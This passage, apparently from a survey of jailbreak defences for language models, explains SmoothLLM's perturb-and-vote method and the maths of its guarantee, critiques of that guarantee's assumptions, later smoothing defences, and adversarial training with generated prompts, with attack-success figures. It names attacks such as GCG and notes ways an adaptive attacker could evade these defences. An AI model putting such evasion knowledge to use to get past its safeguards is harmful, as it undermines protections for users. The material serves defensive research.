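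*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) extends the vote to chatbots. It randomly changes some of the characters in several copies of the prompt, gets an answer to each, and checks which answers are harmful. It then returns an answer from the larger group, harmful or harmless. The method needs no retraining and relies on the fact that many automated attacks fail when some of their characters change. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the text added by GCG could cut that attack's success rate below 1%. The changes also make the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, and the model has to generate an answer for every copy.

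Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added text have changed. If the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the added text, and the defence changes M of them at random, then a single copy is safe with probability

α = Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i)/C(m, M), summed over i from k upwards

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With m = 240, s = 100, M = 24 and k = 6, α is about 98%. The chance that a vote over N copies gives a safe answer is

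Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds. When they changed more characters, attack success fell gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama-2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

They therefore assume only that a small share of copies, such as 5%, remain harmful after k changes. In the example above, this lowers α to about 93%, and a vote over three copies is still safe 98.6% of the time.

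That calculation treats each copy as a separate chance for the attack to fail, but the 5% is an average over many attacks. If 7% of attacks survived every random change and the rest survived none, the defence would stop 93% of them no matter how many copies voted. An attacker can also look for prompts that do not depend on exact spelling. The smoothing theorem for images covers every change within a radius, whereas SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks that meet its fragility assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes.

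Later methods alter the prompt in other ways. *Provable Defense Framework* blocks the model's attention to randomly chosen tokens, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings and takes a vote on each token of the answer. According to the paper, most other voting defences for chatbots need a second language model to judge answers or paraphrase prompts, and this model may need defending too. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) provides an analysis that applies to any defence of this type.

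### Does generated data help, as it does for images?

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They cite Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness needs more data, and argue that small training sets leave models vulnerable to simple rewordings. They used a diffusion language model to generate 1,000 varied prompts for each harmful behaviour in their training set, kept the 16 most effective, and applied a version of CAT to them. The table shows attack success on Llama-3-8B.

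| Training | Any of five attacks | Diffusion attack | Highest of the other four | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 99% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 88% | 88% | 13% | 46.4% |
| Generated prompts without CAT | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts with CAT | 36% | 32% | 8% | 46.4% |
| MixAT and GCG | 77% | 77% | 4% | 45.6% |

As with images, extra data was not enough without adversarial training. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, but nearly all of the combination's lead came from the diffusion attack, which generates prompts the same way the training data was generated. Against the other four attacks, the combination was about as robust as CAT or MixAT. Chen and colleagues did not use the diffusion attack. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the method's average harm score was 8.7, only slightly better than the 10.2 for latent attacks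 with a target answer.

More prompts did help in Hu and colleagues' setting. Raising the number per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, with little change in usefulness. The quality of the prompts also mattered. At equal usefulness, the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of these attacks, while the 16 least effective stopped 39%, fewer than a single effective prompt stopped.

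Language models can also generate the training answers, which is the closest equivalent to pseudo-labels. Sheshadri and colleagues used three language models to produce their harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals, but did not compare these with human-written data. None of the studies described here repeated Carmon and colleagues' main experiment with text, which would mean collecting a large pool of unlabelled prompts and measuring how much robustness it adds.
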